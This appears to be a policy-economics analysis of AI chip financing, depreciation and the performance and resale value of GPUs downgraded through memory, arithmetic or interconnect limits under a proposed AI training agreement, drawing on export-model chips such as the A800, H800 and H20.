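Banks generally assess AI chips on schedules of three to four years, according to Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management, whom 俊熹 cites, but Nvidia says its most specialised chips can earn revenue for a decade. Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how this disagreement affected Nvidia's $500 billion plan for loans secured on chips. Nvidia had said it might guarantee no more than 25% of the chips' later resale value on some deals, but some lenders wanted more. Three banking sources said that Nvidia might have to guarantee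 every deal, or that borrowers might need income from customers with strong credit.

Other sellers have accepted more of the risk. Broadcom helped arrange a $63 billion deal in which a new company buys AI chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom might have to cover the difference between the money owed and the equipment's sale price. 俊熹 reports that Broadcom's maximum exposure is about $43 billion and falls as Anthropic pays rent.

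Companies with weaker credit pay more to borrow. The market yield on bonds that CoreWeave issued in June 2026 rose from about 9.7% to about 15% by mid-October. CoreWeave replied that long-term customer contracts back most of its debt and will bring in enough to repay that part even if no customer renews. The contracts could protect lenders less if a ban on training allowed customers to cancel.

Feeley argues that chips pledged by the weakest borrowers lose value faster than those borrowers repay their loans. Whether this happens depends heavily on how fast rents fall. Suppose an owner borrows 80% of the price of a $30,000 chip on BUZZ's terms and repays the loan in three equal yearly instalments. The debt is about $16,700 after one year and $8,700 after two. If rent falls 20% a year, the chip is worth $20,600 and then $13,400, which covers the debt. If rent falls 40% a year, the chip is worth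 about $12,100 and then $3,200, which is less than the debt in both years.

Rent forecasts leave out the problems of repossession. Lenders to Elon Musk's AI company xAI have the right to take over its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster after a default and rent it to others. McNulty points out that the cluster's value depends on its condition and on staff who know how to keep it running, neither of which a distant lender can easily inspect. In a separate $43 billion deal, SpaceX will lease Nvidia chips for five years and must pay whatever happens. Morales (2026) reports in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* that the creditors still want to be able to sell the chips after a default and worry that SpaceX could send them into orbit.

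### Four values for the same chip

These measures can produce very different claims for compensation. The table below applies them to the $30,000 H100 three years after purchase, assuming the owner deducted the full cost for tax immediately. The market values use the earlier assumptions about occupancy, running costs and discounting, with rent falling 20% a year and four more years of service.

| Measure | Value | Assumption |
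|---|---|---|
| Book value | $15,000 | Six-year straight-line life |
| Tax value | $0 | Full deduction in the first year |
| Collateral value | $3,750–$6,000 | Lender advances 50–80% of the value left on a four-year schedule |
| Market value, weak rents | $11,400 | Rent starts at $1.50 an hour |
| Market value, strong rents | $32,200 | Rent starts at $2.74 an hour |

During a shortage, the owner would ask for market value and the government would prefer book value. If rents collapsed, they would swap positions. A lender would care most about whether the payment covered the outstanding loan. The government could also argue for the tax value of zero, but that would ignore income the chip could still earn.

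If owners were paid book value, those who had assumed longer lives would receive more for identical chips. A three-year-old chip bought for $30,000, with no expected resale income, has a book value of $12,000 on Amazon's five-year schedule, about $13,600 on Meta's 5.5-year schedule and $15,000 on CoreWeave's six-year schedule. Chips waiting for an unfinished data centre could qualify for their full cost, because depreciation starts only when a company puts equipment into service.

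Book value also doesn't directly measure the cost of a downgrade. A depreciation schedule can show that the chip's book value is $15,000 before the government acts, but not how much of that value the chip would lose without its fast interconnect or half its memory. Compensating the owner for a partial loss requires estimating what work the chip can still do and what customers would pay for it.

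## What work can a downgraded chip still do?

A downgrade slows some kinds of work much more than others. An H100 keeps most of its speed at generating answers when its arithmetic speed is halved. Removing the fast links inside a server can reduce its output by more than half on a large model, but may not reduce it at all on a small one. The income an owner keeps therefore depends on which part of the hardware limits each job.

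### How inference uses a chip

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the prompt's tokens together, so it can load a parameter from memory once and use it for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Arithmetic speed is the main limit. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to load the parameters again for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that decode for a single user needs only one or two arithmetic operations per byte loaded. An H100 can perform almost 300 operations in the time it takes to load a byte. Most of its arithmetic capacity therefore sits idle, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its memory, limits its speed.

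Operators use the idle capacity by batching, or writing answers for many users at once, so that one load of the parameters serves them all. In *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving*, Jiang, Glušac and colleagues (2026) measured prompt reading and answer writing on an RTX PRO 6000, an Nvidia workstation card. Reading a 32,000-token prompt used 49% of the card's peak arithmetic speed. Writing answers used 76% of its memory bandwidth with one user and 93% with 37 users.

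This formula gives the highest possible writing speed for one user:

Tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the active parameters

Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory, so it can generate at most 209 tokens per second for one user. If a downgrade cut its bandwidth by 40%, the maximum would fall to 126.

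With many users, the chip also has to read the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every token in each conversation. *PipeAxes* (2026) gives the cache's size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. For Llama 3.1 8B that is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2, or about 131 kilobytes. A conversation of 8,192 tokens therefore needs 1.07 gigabytes, and the maximum for n users becomes:

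Tokens per second = n × memory bandwidth / (16 + 1.07 × n)

Bandwidth here is in gigabytes per second. The table shows this formula's results for an H100 that serves as many of these conversations as its memory can hold.

| Downgrade | Memory | Bandwidth (per second) | Users | Maximum tokens per second | Output kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 GB | 3,350 GB | 59 | 2,490 | 100% |
| Half the bandwidth | 80 GB | 1,675 GB | 59 | 1,250 | 50% |
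| Half the capacity | 40 GB | 3,350 GB | 22 | 1,860 | 75% |
| Two of five memory stacks disabled | 48 GB | 2,010 GB | 29 | 1,240 | 50% |
| Three-quarters of the capacity | 20 GB | 3,350 GB | 3 | 520 | 21% |

These figures leave out prompt reading and the memory that the software itself needs. They show that halving the memory capacity reduces output by only a quarter, because the chip has less cache to read at each step. But most of the remaining output disappears as capacity approaches 16 gigabytes, and below that the model no longer fits unless the owner compresses it.

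### Less memory

The output a chip loses when its memory is cut can vary widely, as a comparison of two Nvidia chips shows. The GB200 has 192 gigabytes of memory and the GB300 has 288, with the same bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* tested both on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a sparse model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. At reply speeds of 16 to 36 tokens per second for each user, the GB300 produced between 1.2 and 2.83 times as many tokens as the GB200. By that measure, a GB300 that lost a third of its memory could lose 17% to 65% of its output.

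The gap between the GB300 and the GB200 was widest at about 27 tokens per second, where the GB200's smaller memory limited it to smaller batches. The GB300 also does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast, so memory does not explain the whole difference.

### Less arithmetic speed or precision

Cutting a chip's arithmetic speed does little harm to writing. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) simulated an H100 running BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Halving the processor cores made each token take 22% longer to write. The paper also presents a chip design with the H100's memory and about 55% of its arithmetic speed. In simulation, this chip kept 97% of the H100's writing performance and 69% of its reading performance. Nvidia similarly cut arithmetic speed but not memory in the H20, which it designed to comply with American export rules.

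*LIMINAL* (2025) also found that arithmetic speed rarely limits decode, but that it can when a chip runs the sparse model DeepSeek-V3 for many users with short conversations. Owners who process requests in large batches to sell tokens cheaply would therefore lose more from a cut in arithmetic speed than the simulations of BLOOM suggest.

The loss also depends on what customers use the chip for. In the Microsoft records that Zhang and colleagues used, a typical code-completion request had 1,500 prompt tokens and only 13 answer tokens, so a chip that processed prompts more slowly would hurt that service badly. Coding agents, however, can reuse stored results for most of the prompt. In the records that Jiang and colleagues analysed, the median agent step added 875 new tokens to a stored context of about 119,000 and then wrote 214 tokens. A chip owner running coding agents would probably lose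 more from a memory cut than from an equal cut in arithmetic speed.

Removing low-precision arithmetic also affects reading prompts more than writing responses. A chip can store parameters at four bits each and convert them to 16 bits just before using them. Han and Qu (2026), in *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*, did this on Nvidia's RTX A5000, an older workstation card, and reduced Llama 3.1 8B from about 16 gigabytes to less than seven. A chip without 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic could still save memory and bandwidth this way.

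### A cap on traffic between servers

Separate copies of a model don't need to communicate to read or write, so a traffic cap should leave both at full speed. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this on a small scale, using two servers with two A100s each and a 100-gigabit Ethernet connection between them. They recorded the traffic between the servers during training, when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small sparse model across both servers, and during inference, when they ran models that produce text, images and five-second videos.

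| Work | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Training | 2–3 GB per second |
| Text | About 10 kB per second |
| Images | Peaks near 700 kB per second |
| Video | Below 1 MB per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a cap of 1 megabyte per second. All three kinds of inference stayed below it once the models had loaded, while training used 2,000 to 3,000 times as much. This eases the earlier concern that a cap would rule out image and video models. But the test generated one image every two seconds, and a server twice as fast could exceed the cap.

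A bandwidth cap would have to grow with the number of chips that share it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips running the large model DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 megabytes per second for text alone, more than the limit that worked for their two-chip servers.

Loading a model in a reasonable time would also exceed the cap. At 1 megabyte per second, Llama 3.1 8B would take almost four and a half hours to load. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which occupies about 800 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, would take more than nine days. Scher and Thiergart proposed allowing an occasional fast connection, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending models through a trusted server that checks them first.

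The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of traffic differ, but weaker evidence about large data centres. Its servers had no NVLink, so the chips inside each one communicated over PCIe, a slower standard connection. The monitoring software also ran on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say it would be trivial to fake the readings there. A lasting downgrade would need a limit that the owner could not easily switch off.

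The experiment does not measure one drawback of a cap. Large operators often read prompts on one set of machines and write answers on another, which requires sending the KV cache between them. For a 32,000-token prompt, *PipeAxes* gives transfer times of 103 to 275 seconds for three mid-sized models over a 250-megabit-per-second connection. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, the transfer would take between 54 minutes and 2.4 hours, so each set of machines would have to do both jobs.

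In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, an operator needed 25 eight-H100 machines if it separated the two phases and 36 if it combined them, to serve the same coding requests within the same time limits. This suggests that an owner who could no longer separate the phases would keep about 69% of the machines' useful output. Larger groups could avoid much of this loss by dividing the work internally.

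The other drawback affects models that do not fit inside one group. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, which is less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs, while eight B200s hold 1,440. An operator could split a model's layers between two groups, but the cap would make this very slow. *PipeAxes* reports traffic of 16 kilobytes per token for one 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the cap would limit the two groups to a combined total of about 60 tokens per second for all users.

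### Loss of NVLink

Removing NVLink also slows communication between chips in the same server. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to other chips over NVLink, but only about 64 over the PCIe connection listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Slower links between chips don't affect a model that fits on one chip. For larger models, the loss of performance depends on how the operator divides the work. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several chips, which usually have to combine their results twice per layer for every token. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers, so the chips exchange data only between blocks. This requires much less traffic, but chips can sit idle while they wait for earlier layers to finish.

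Chips using tensor parallelism spend a lot of time communicating, even over fast links. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) found that communication could take up 30–40% of writing time in tests at Dell. Nvidia estimates that one query to Llama 3.1 70B, with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, can require each chip to send up to 20 gigabytes. Sending that much takes about 0.04 seconds at the H100's NVLink speed and 0.3 seconds over PCIe. At 1 megabyte per second it would take more than five hours, so regulators would have to cap the traffic entering and leaving a group of cooperating chips, not the traffic between them.

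Bandwidth is only part of the problem. The time for each exchange is roughly:

Time = fixed delay + data sent / bandwidth

While a model is writing, its chips exchange small amounts of data very often, so the fixed delay in each exchange matters most. Jiang and colleagues timed exchanges of 64 kilobytes among eight processors. Each exchange took 21 microseconds over fast links between chips made by the company Tenstorrent, and 257 microseconds over ordinary networking software on an Nvidia server. A model that needs 130 such exchanges per writing step would spend about 3 milliseconds on them with the fast links and 33 milliseconds with the networking software.

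Jiang and colleagues then made the Tenstorrent chips behave as if they had the slow links. The table shows how much of their speed the chips kept on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Chips sharing the model | Reading speed kept | Writing speed kept, eight users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 88% |
| 4 | 61% | 63% |
| 8 | 38% | 40% |

Across three models and a range of settings, slow links cut output by 23.5% to 67.4%. These links were much slower than PCIe, so removing only NVLink would probably reduce output by less.

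Pipeline parallelism can avoid most of the output loss caused by slow links in some systems. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compared slow and fast links between two small Nvidia machines. The slow link kept 39–60% of the fast link's output with tensor parallelism and 93–96% with pipeline parallelism.

Larger servers may not benefit as much. In *RTX PRO 6000 vs Datacenter GPUs* (2025), Dmitry Trifonov, whose company rents out chips, compared H100s with RTX PRO 6000 cards, which have no NVLink. On a model that fitted on either chip, one RTX card produced 5% more tokens than one H100. When four chips had to share a model, the H100s produced 31% more, and with eight chips they produced nearly three times as much. Trifonov also tried pipeline parallelism on the RTX cards, but it was slower overall than tensor parallelism. The missing NVLink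 accounts for only part of the gap, because the chips also differ in other ways, including memory bandwidth.

There is also evidence that NVLink sometimes matters little. Han and Qu tested two RTX A5000 cards communicating over NVLink and then over PCIe, and found similar speeds for the small exchanges that writing requires, because the time needed to start and coordinate each exchange outweighed the difference in bandwidth. On the related A6000 card, however, *DeInfer* (2026) found that communication dominated running time without NVLink, and that the problem grew as more chips shared the model.

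None of these tests removed NVLink from an H100 server, but together they suggest that by doing so an owner would lose almost nothing on single-chip models, a moderate share on models that need two to four chips, and perhaps half or more on models that need eight.

For newer chips, a milder option is to shrink the NVLink group instead of removing NVLink. A GB200 rack links 72 chips, while a standard B200 server links eight very similar ones. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compared the two systems' output per chip at different reply speeds.

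| Tokens per second for each user | GB200, 72 linked chips | B200, 8 linked chips | Output kept in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 87% |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 74% |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 45% |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 23% |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 77% |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 104% |

DeepSeek-R1 is a sparse model that sends each token to eight of 256 specialised blocks of parameters in most of its layers. Spreading those blocks over many chips makes each chip more efficient, but only if the links between the chips are fast enough. An owner who sells slow, cheap tokens would lose little from a smaller group of linked chips, while one who promises customers 125 tokens per second would lose three-quarters of the output. The B200 servers in this test could also send each other 50 gigabytes per second per chip. A traffic cap would remove that connection, so an owner who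 faced both a cap and a smaller group would probably lose more than the table shows.

### Small models, fine-tuning, science and graphics

Running small models is the use most likely to survive for most downgraded chips. Each model fits on a single chip, so neither a traffic cap nor the loss of NVLink matters, and compression lets it fit in reduced memory. An owner of eight chips can run eight separate copies. In Trifonov's test of this setup, a million tokens cost $0.30 on RTX cards without NVLink and $0.31 on H100s.

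Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a modest amount of further training, can also continue within one group. By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 5 × 10^18. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could finish in about 25 minutes. Spreading the job across several servers would exceed the cap, as the fine-tuning runs by Sarbakysh and Moskvin did.

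Scientific computing varies more in how much the chips must communicate. A laboratory that tests thousands of molecules independently can give each chip its own share. A weather model divides the atmosphere into regions, and the chips have to exchange conditions at the boundaries after every time step. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would probably confine a weather model to a single group of chips, though Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test weather models. Many simulations also need 64-bit numbers, so a downgrade that removed high-precision arithmetic would rule out those simulations even if the chip could still run inference.

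Data-centre chips are poorly suited to graphics work. The H100 has no display output and very little hardware for rendering images, so film studios and designers would usually prefer workstation cards. The H100 remains good at generating images with an AI model, which is a different kind of work from rendering.

### Why a more useful chip is also a greater risk

Most of the abilities that make a chip valuable for inference also help with training. Group size matters most, because a traffic cap doesn't stop training inside a group. The table shows how long one isolated group, running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, would take to reach the limits in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from 10^22 operations (approval required) to 10^24 (banned).

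| Group | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 37 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 128 H100s | 2.3 days | 23 days | 7.5 months |
| 72 GB200 chips | 1.6 days | 16 days | 5.3 months |

Scher and Thiergart used groups of 128 H100s in their example because large groups run inference efficiently. Such a group could reach the banned level in less than eight months without sending anything through the cap. Groups of eight would take ten years, but their owners could lose much of their income from large models. Inspectors would therefore still need to monitor large groups, which reduces the savings that justify a downgrade. The low-communication training methods described earlier weaken the cap further.

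A chip without NVLink can still train a model on its own, although training across several such chips is slower. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes a way to train models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single chip, and its tests include an A100 connected through PCIe. Training this way would be far too slow to produce a frontier model from scratch, but it could be enough to change an existing model's behavior.

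Cutting arithmetic speed is a better trade than cutting memory bandwidth, because it slows training more and writing less. Training resembles prompt reading in that the chip processes many tokens together and is limited mainly by arithmetic speed. Halving arithmetic speed would roughly double the times in the table, but the simulated H100 kept about 82% of its writing speed. Cutting bandwidth by 40% lowers the maximum writing speed by 40%, but it slowed prompt reading by only 17% in simulation and would probably slow training by a similar amount. A bandwidth cut would therefore take away a lot of owners' income while restricting training only weakly.

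Even cutting a chip's arithmetic performance does not rule out the kind of training that worried Scher and Thiergart, in which most of the computation is inference. Reinforcement learning already works this way. A model produces many attempts at a task, and developers train it on the ones that score well. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not settle whether a traffic cap would prevent this. If it does not, a chip that generates answers quickly for customers can generate training attempts just as quickly.

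## What would a buyer pay for a downgraded chip?

The price of a downgraded chip depends on what it can still do, what else buyers can get, and whether they wanted the lost ability. The closest evidence comes from chips that Nvidia limited before selling them. Dividing the price of a limited chip by the price of the full version gives a rough retention ratio, the share of its value that a chip keeps after downgrading.

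### Slower links between chips: the A800 and H800

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 modified to meet the limit on link speed, as TechSpot's *Chinese tech companies are spending billions on nerfed Nvidia GPUs* explains. Nvidia cut the chip's NVLink speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and left its memory and AI computing speed unchanged. The H800, a similar version of the H100, had its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and lost most of its speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models don't need.

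Chinese buyers paid about as much for downgraded chips as for full ones. Four large companies ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, or $10,000 each, according to *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023). ByteDance spent around $1 billion in 2023 on about 100,000 A100s and H800s, according to *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (Tom's Hardware, 2023). H800s cost more than A100s, so ByteDance probably paid less than $10,000 for each A100, the full version of the A800. By that comparison, the A800 sold at no discount to the A100.

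The H800 cost about 250,000 yuan ($35,000), according to TechPowerUp. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, or $31,000 each, so the H800's price was roughly 110% of the H100's.

Fear of new restrictions affected prices more than the slower links did. The price of an A800 card rose from about 90,000 to 110,000 yuan in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears* (2023).

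The A800 and H800 kept their price partly because they could still train large models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The United States banned exports of both chips in October 2023. An agreement that required the same downgrade would cost owners very little but would also do little to prevent training.

### Less arithmetic, more memory: the H20

The H20, which Nvidia introduced in late 2023, is closer to a downgrade aimed at training. Its peak 16-bit arithmetic speed is about 15% of the H100's. But it has full-speed NVLink, more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and higher memory bandwidth (4,000 gigabytes per second instead of 3,350). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes it as ill-suited to training large models but ideal for inference.

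Nvidia first quoted Chinese distributors $12,000 to $15,000 per H20, according to The Standard's *New Nvidia AI chip to match Huawei on price*. By May 2024 distributors were charging about 100,000 yuan ($13,805), in some cases more than 10% below the price of Huawei's competing Ascend 910B. South China Morning Post's *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* (2024) also reports that only five state-linked buyers had shown interest in the H20 over six months, compared with more than a dozen for the 910B. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said the H20 cost more to make than the H100 because of its extra memory, yet sold for half the price, which gives a retention ratio of 50%.

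By September 2025 the H20 cost $10,000 to $12,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025). That was 32–38% of the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give. Demand had recovered because Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers could not supply enough chips.

Nvidia was also planning the B30A, a downgraded Blackwell chip for China with 30–50% less performance than the full version, according to TrendForce. The B30A was expected to offer up to six times the H20's performance for about twice its price, and Chinese companies considered that a good deal. The prices of downgraded chips therefore don't rise in proportion to their arithmetic speed.

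### The H20 write-down

On 9 April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export H20s to China. The chips worked as well as before, but their main market had closed, and Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and commitments to suppliers. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

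Nvidia recovered some of the value in the following quarter, when it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the earlier charge, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). That customer faced no export restrictions and could have bought other chips, so the sale shows that demand for the H20 existed outside China. Nvidia did not disclose the price per chip, so a retention ratio can't be calculated from the sale.

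The Chinese market did not recover in the same way. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the United States agreed to allow H20 exports in return for 15% of the revenue, while Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call attributes this to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. An official decision can therefore remove most of the demand for a downgraded chip even when the chip is useful and legal to sell.

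### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a full Hopper chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the United States taking 25%. According to TrendForce, Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, although only about 700,000 were in stock. The downgraded H20 had sold in China for $10,000 to $12,000, or 37–44% of the H200's price.

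Comparing system prices instead of chip prices makes the H20 look misleadingly expensive relative to the H200. Finviz's *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market* reports that an eight-chip H200 module cost close to 1.5 million yuan. A server with eight H20s cost 1.1–1.3 million yuan in 2024, or 73–87% as much. But the H20 price covers a whole server, while the H200 module price seems to cover little besides the chips, since eight H200s at $27,000 each cost about 1.5 million yuan.

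The H20 has 83% of the H200's memory bandwidth, 68% of its memory and 15% of its arithmetic speed, and it sold for 44% of the H200's price. Memory bandwidth largely determines how fast a chip generates text, so buyers who cared only about that speed should have paid much more than 44%. H200 buyers were also paying for faster prompt processing and the ability to train models.

Few of the H200s ordered were delivered. In January 2026 the United States issued rules that let China buy up to half as many H200s as American customers did, which could have meant 2 million chips, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). Chinese customs then held shipments at the border. Resellers valued H200 servers at 50% above the official Chinese price, according to *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (Tom's Hardware).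 A similar markup on each chip would lower the H20's ratio to 25–30%.

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer of 2026, but Chinese regulators wanted each company to keep most of its allowance in Hong Kong. The city lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, the stored chips would be worth about $16 billion, but they earn no revenue while in storage.

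### Limited and full chips in open markets

Buyers outside China can choose between H100s with and without full NVLink. The standard data-centre version, called SXM, connects eight chips over NVLink. The PCIe card can use NVLink only with one neighbouring card. In 2025 the cloud company Lambda listed single PCIe cards at $2.49 an hour, which was 76% of its $3.29 price for single SXM chips.

A customer who rents one chip has no use for NVLink, so the price gap must come from other differences. The PCIe card has fewer processor cores and 40% less memory bandwidth. A customer who needs eight linked chips would probably want a larger discount.

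Comparing rents also overstates a downgraded chip's relative value, because running costs stay the same when rent falls. If the $35,800 H100 in the earlier example earned 76% as much rent, it would be worth about $22,400, or 62% as much.

Comparing the H100 with the H200 gives a rough idea of how cutting memory affects a chip's price, because both use the same processor. The H100 has 43% less memory and 30% less memory bandwidth. In late November 2026, it rented for 43% of the H200's price. That ratio was probably unusually low, since SpaceX was offering H200s for about $5 an hour that month, and using that price would raise the ratio to 59%.

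The RTX PRO 6000 has no NVLink and a little over half of the H100's memory bandwidth. It sold for roughly $8,500 in 2025, or 24–34% of the $25,000 to $35,000 that sellers asked for an H100 card in July 2026. Trifonov's tests, described earlier, suggest that a buyer who cared only about output should pay about 105% of the H100's price for a card that runs small models, 76% if four cards share a model, and roughly a third if eight do. The actual price may be lower because Nvidia also sells the card to designers and engineers, many of whom would not pay data-centre prices, and because the card uses a cheaper type of memory. According to Nvidia, nearly 90 companies were adopting servers built around RTX PRO cards by August 2025, so there is demand for chips without NVLink.

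Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining show how a downgrade can leave the price unchanged. In February 2021 the company released the RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. It later added limiters to other cards without lowering their recommended prices. Miners would earn less from these cards, but gamers lost nothing, and during a shortage there were enough gamers to buy them.

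The mining limiter was also easy to defeat. Within weeks of the RTX 3060's launch, Nvidia accidentally released software that disabled the limiter on that card, and by May 2022 outside programmers had restored full mining speed on most limited cards. If buyers expect to undo a downgrade, they will pay more for the chip. A high resale price may therefore mean the downgrade is easy to undo.

### What distorts the retention ratios

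| Limited chip | Compared with | Main loss | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | One-third of NVLink speed | 100% |
| H800 | H100 | More than half of NVLink speed | 110% |
| H20 | H100 | 85% of arithmetic speed | 32–50% |
| H20 | H200 | 85% of arithmetic speed, one-third of memory | 37–44% |
| H100 | H200 | 43% of memory, 30% of bandwidth | 43–59% of rent |
| H100 PCIe | H100 SXM | Most NVLink connections, 40% of bandwidth | 76% of rent |
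| RTX PRO 6000 | H100 | NVLink, almost half of bandwidth | 24–34% |
| Mining-limited cards | Unlimited cards | About half of Ethereum mining speed | 100% of list price |

The largest distortion in the prices Chinese buyers paid was their lack of alternatives. They could not legally buy an A100 or H100 after 2022, and Chinese manufacturers could not meet demand. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that even in December 2025, the H200 was about 30% more powerful than Huawei's best chip, and that Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027. Buyers with so few alternatives will pay nearly full price for a downgraded chip.

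Comparing a Chinese price with an American one can therefore be very misleading. A server with eight B300s cost about $550,000 in the United States and $1 million in China, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by late November 2026 sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. The H800's ratio of 110% has this problem because it divides a Chinese price by one from outside China. The H20's ratio to the H200 is more reliable because it uses Chinese prices for both chips.

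Export models were also new, and Nvidia designed them to work well within the limits. It partly made up for the H20's slow arithmetic by adding memory, which the owner of an H100 already in service could not do. A buyer of a converted chip would worry about wear, poor workmanship and the loss of Nvidia's warranty. For these reasons, the H20's ratio may be too high for a converted H100.

Other features of the H20 make its ratio too low. Its arithmetic performance was cut very deeply, and a milder cut would leave more value. It also sold for less than the H200 partly because the H200 could train large models. If an agreement banned that training, buyers would stop paying for the ability, and the prices of the two chips would move closer together. The owner would still lose the training value, but the ban would cause that loss whether or not anyone converted the chip.

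For a deep cut in arithmetic speed, 35–50% is a reasonable starting range. The evidence on removing NVLink is weaker. The H100 PCIe and the RTX PRO 6000 suggest a range from a quarter to three-fifths of full value, but both also have slower memory, so the lack of NVLink doesn't explain the whole discount. None of these comparisons covers a cap on traffic between servers.

### How an agreement would change demand

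All these ratios come from markets in which training was legal and manufacturers kept releasing better chips. An agreement would change both conditions and therefore the price of every chip.

A training ban would remove some demand immediately. The amount depends on how companies divide their computing power, and the best public data cover only OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on inference. Phillips-Robins notes that most of OpenAI's computing that year went to research rather than to training or running public models.

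A ban would probably remove less than the 70% of demand that these figures suggest, because OpenAI does more research than most owners of AI chips and inference has grown since 2024 as coding agents have spread. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also allow small experiments, but it would restrict research that advances frontier AI, which would reduce demand more than a limit on large training runs alone. A loss of 25–50% of total demand is plausible for a worked example.

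Limits on new production, by contrast, would raise prices. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled in price to as much as $82,000 in June 2026, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Scher and colleagues propose tracking newly made chips, and Plan A would control their production. Either could allow many or few new chips, so the effect on prices would depend on the limits governments chose.

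### An example in which rents rise or fall

This formula estimates the new rent:

New rent = old rent × (demand / supply)^(1/e)

Demand is the amount of computing customers would want at the old rent, and supply is the amount working chips provide. Both start at 100. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly customers respond to price. If e is 1, a 1% fall in rent leads them to use about 1% more computing.

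The table compares two possible outcomes two years after an agreement, starting from the H100 rent of $2.74 an hour. In both, 9% of existing chips fail each year and nobody repairs them.

| | Weak demand, more chips | Strong demand, no new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost to the ban | 50 | 25 |
| Growth in remaining demand | 20% | 100% |
| Demand after two years | 60 | 150 |
| Old chips still working | 83 | 83 |
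| New chips | 40 | 0 |
| Total supply | 123 | 83 |
| Rent if e = 1 | $1.34 | $4.95 |
| Rent if e = 2 | $1.91 | $3.68 |

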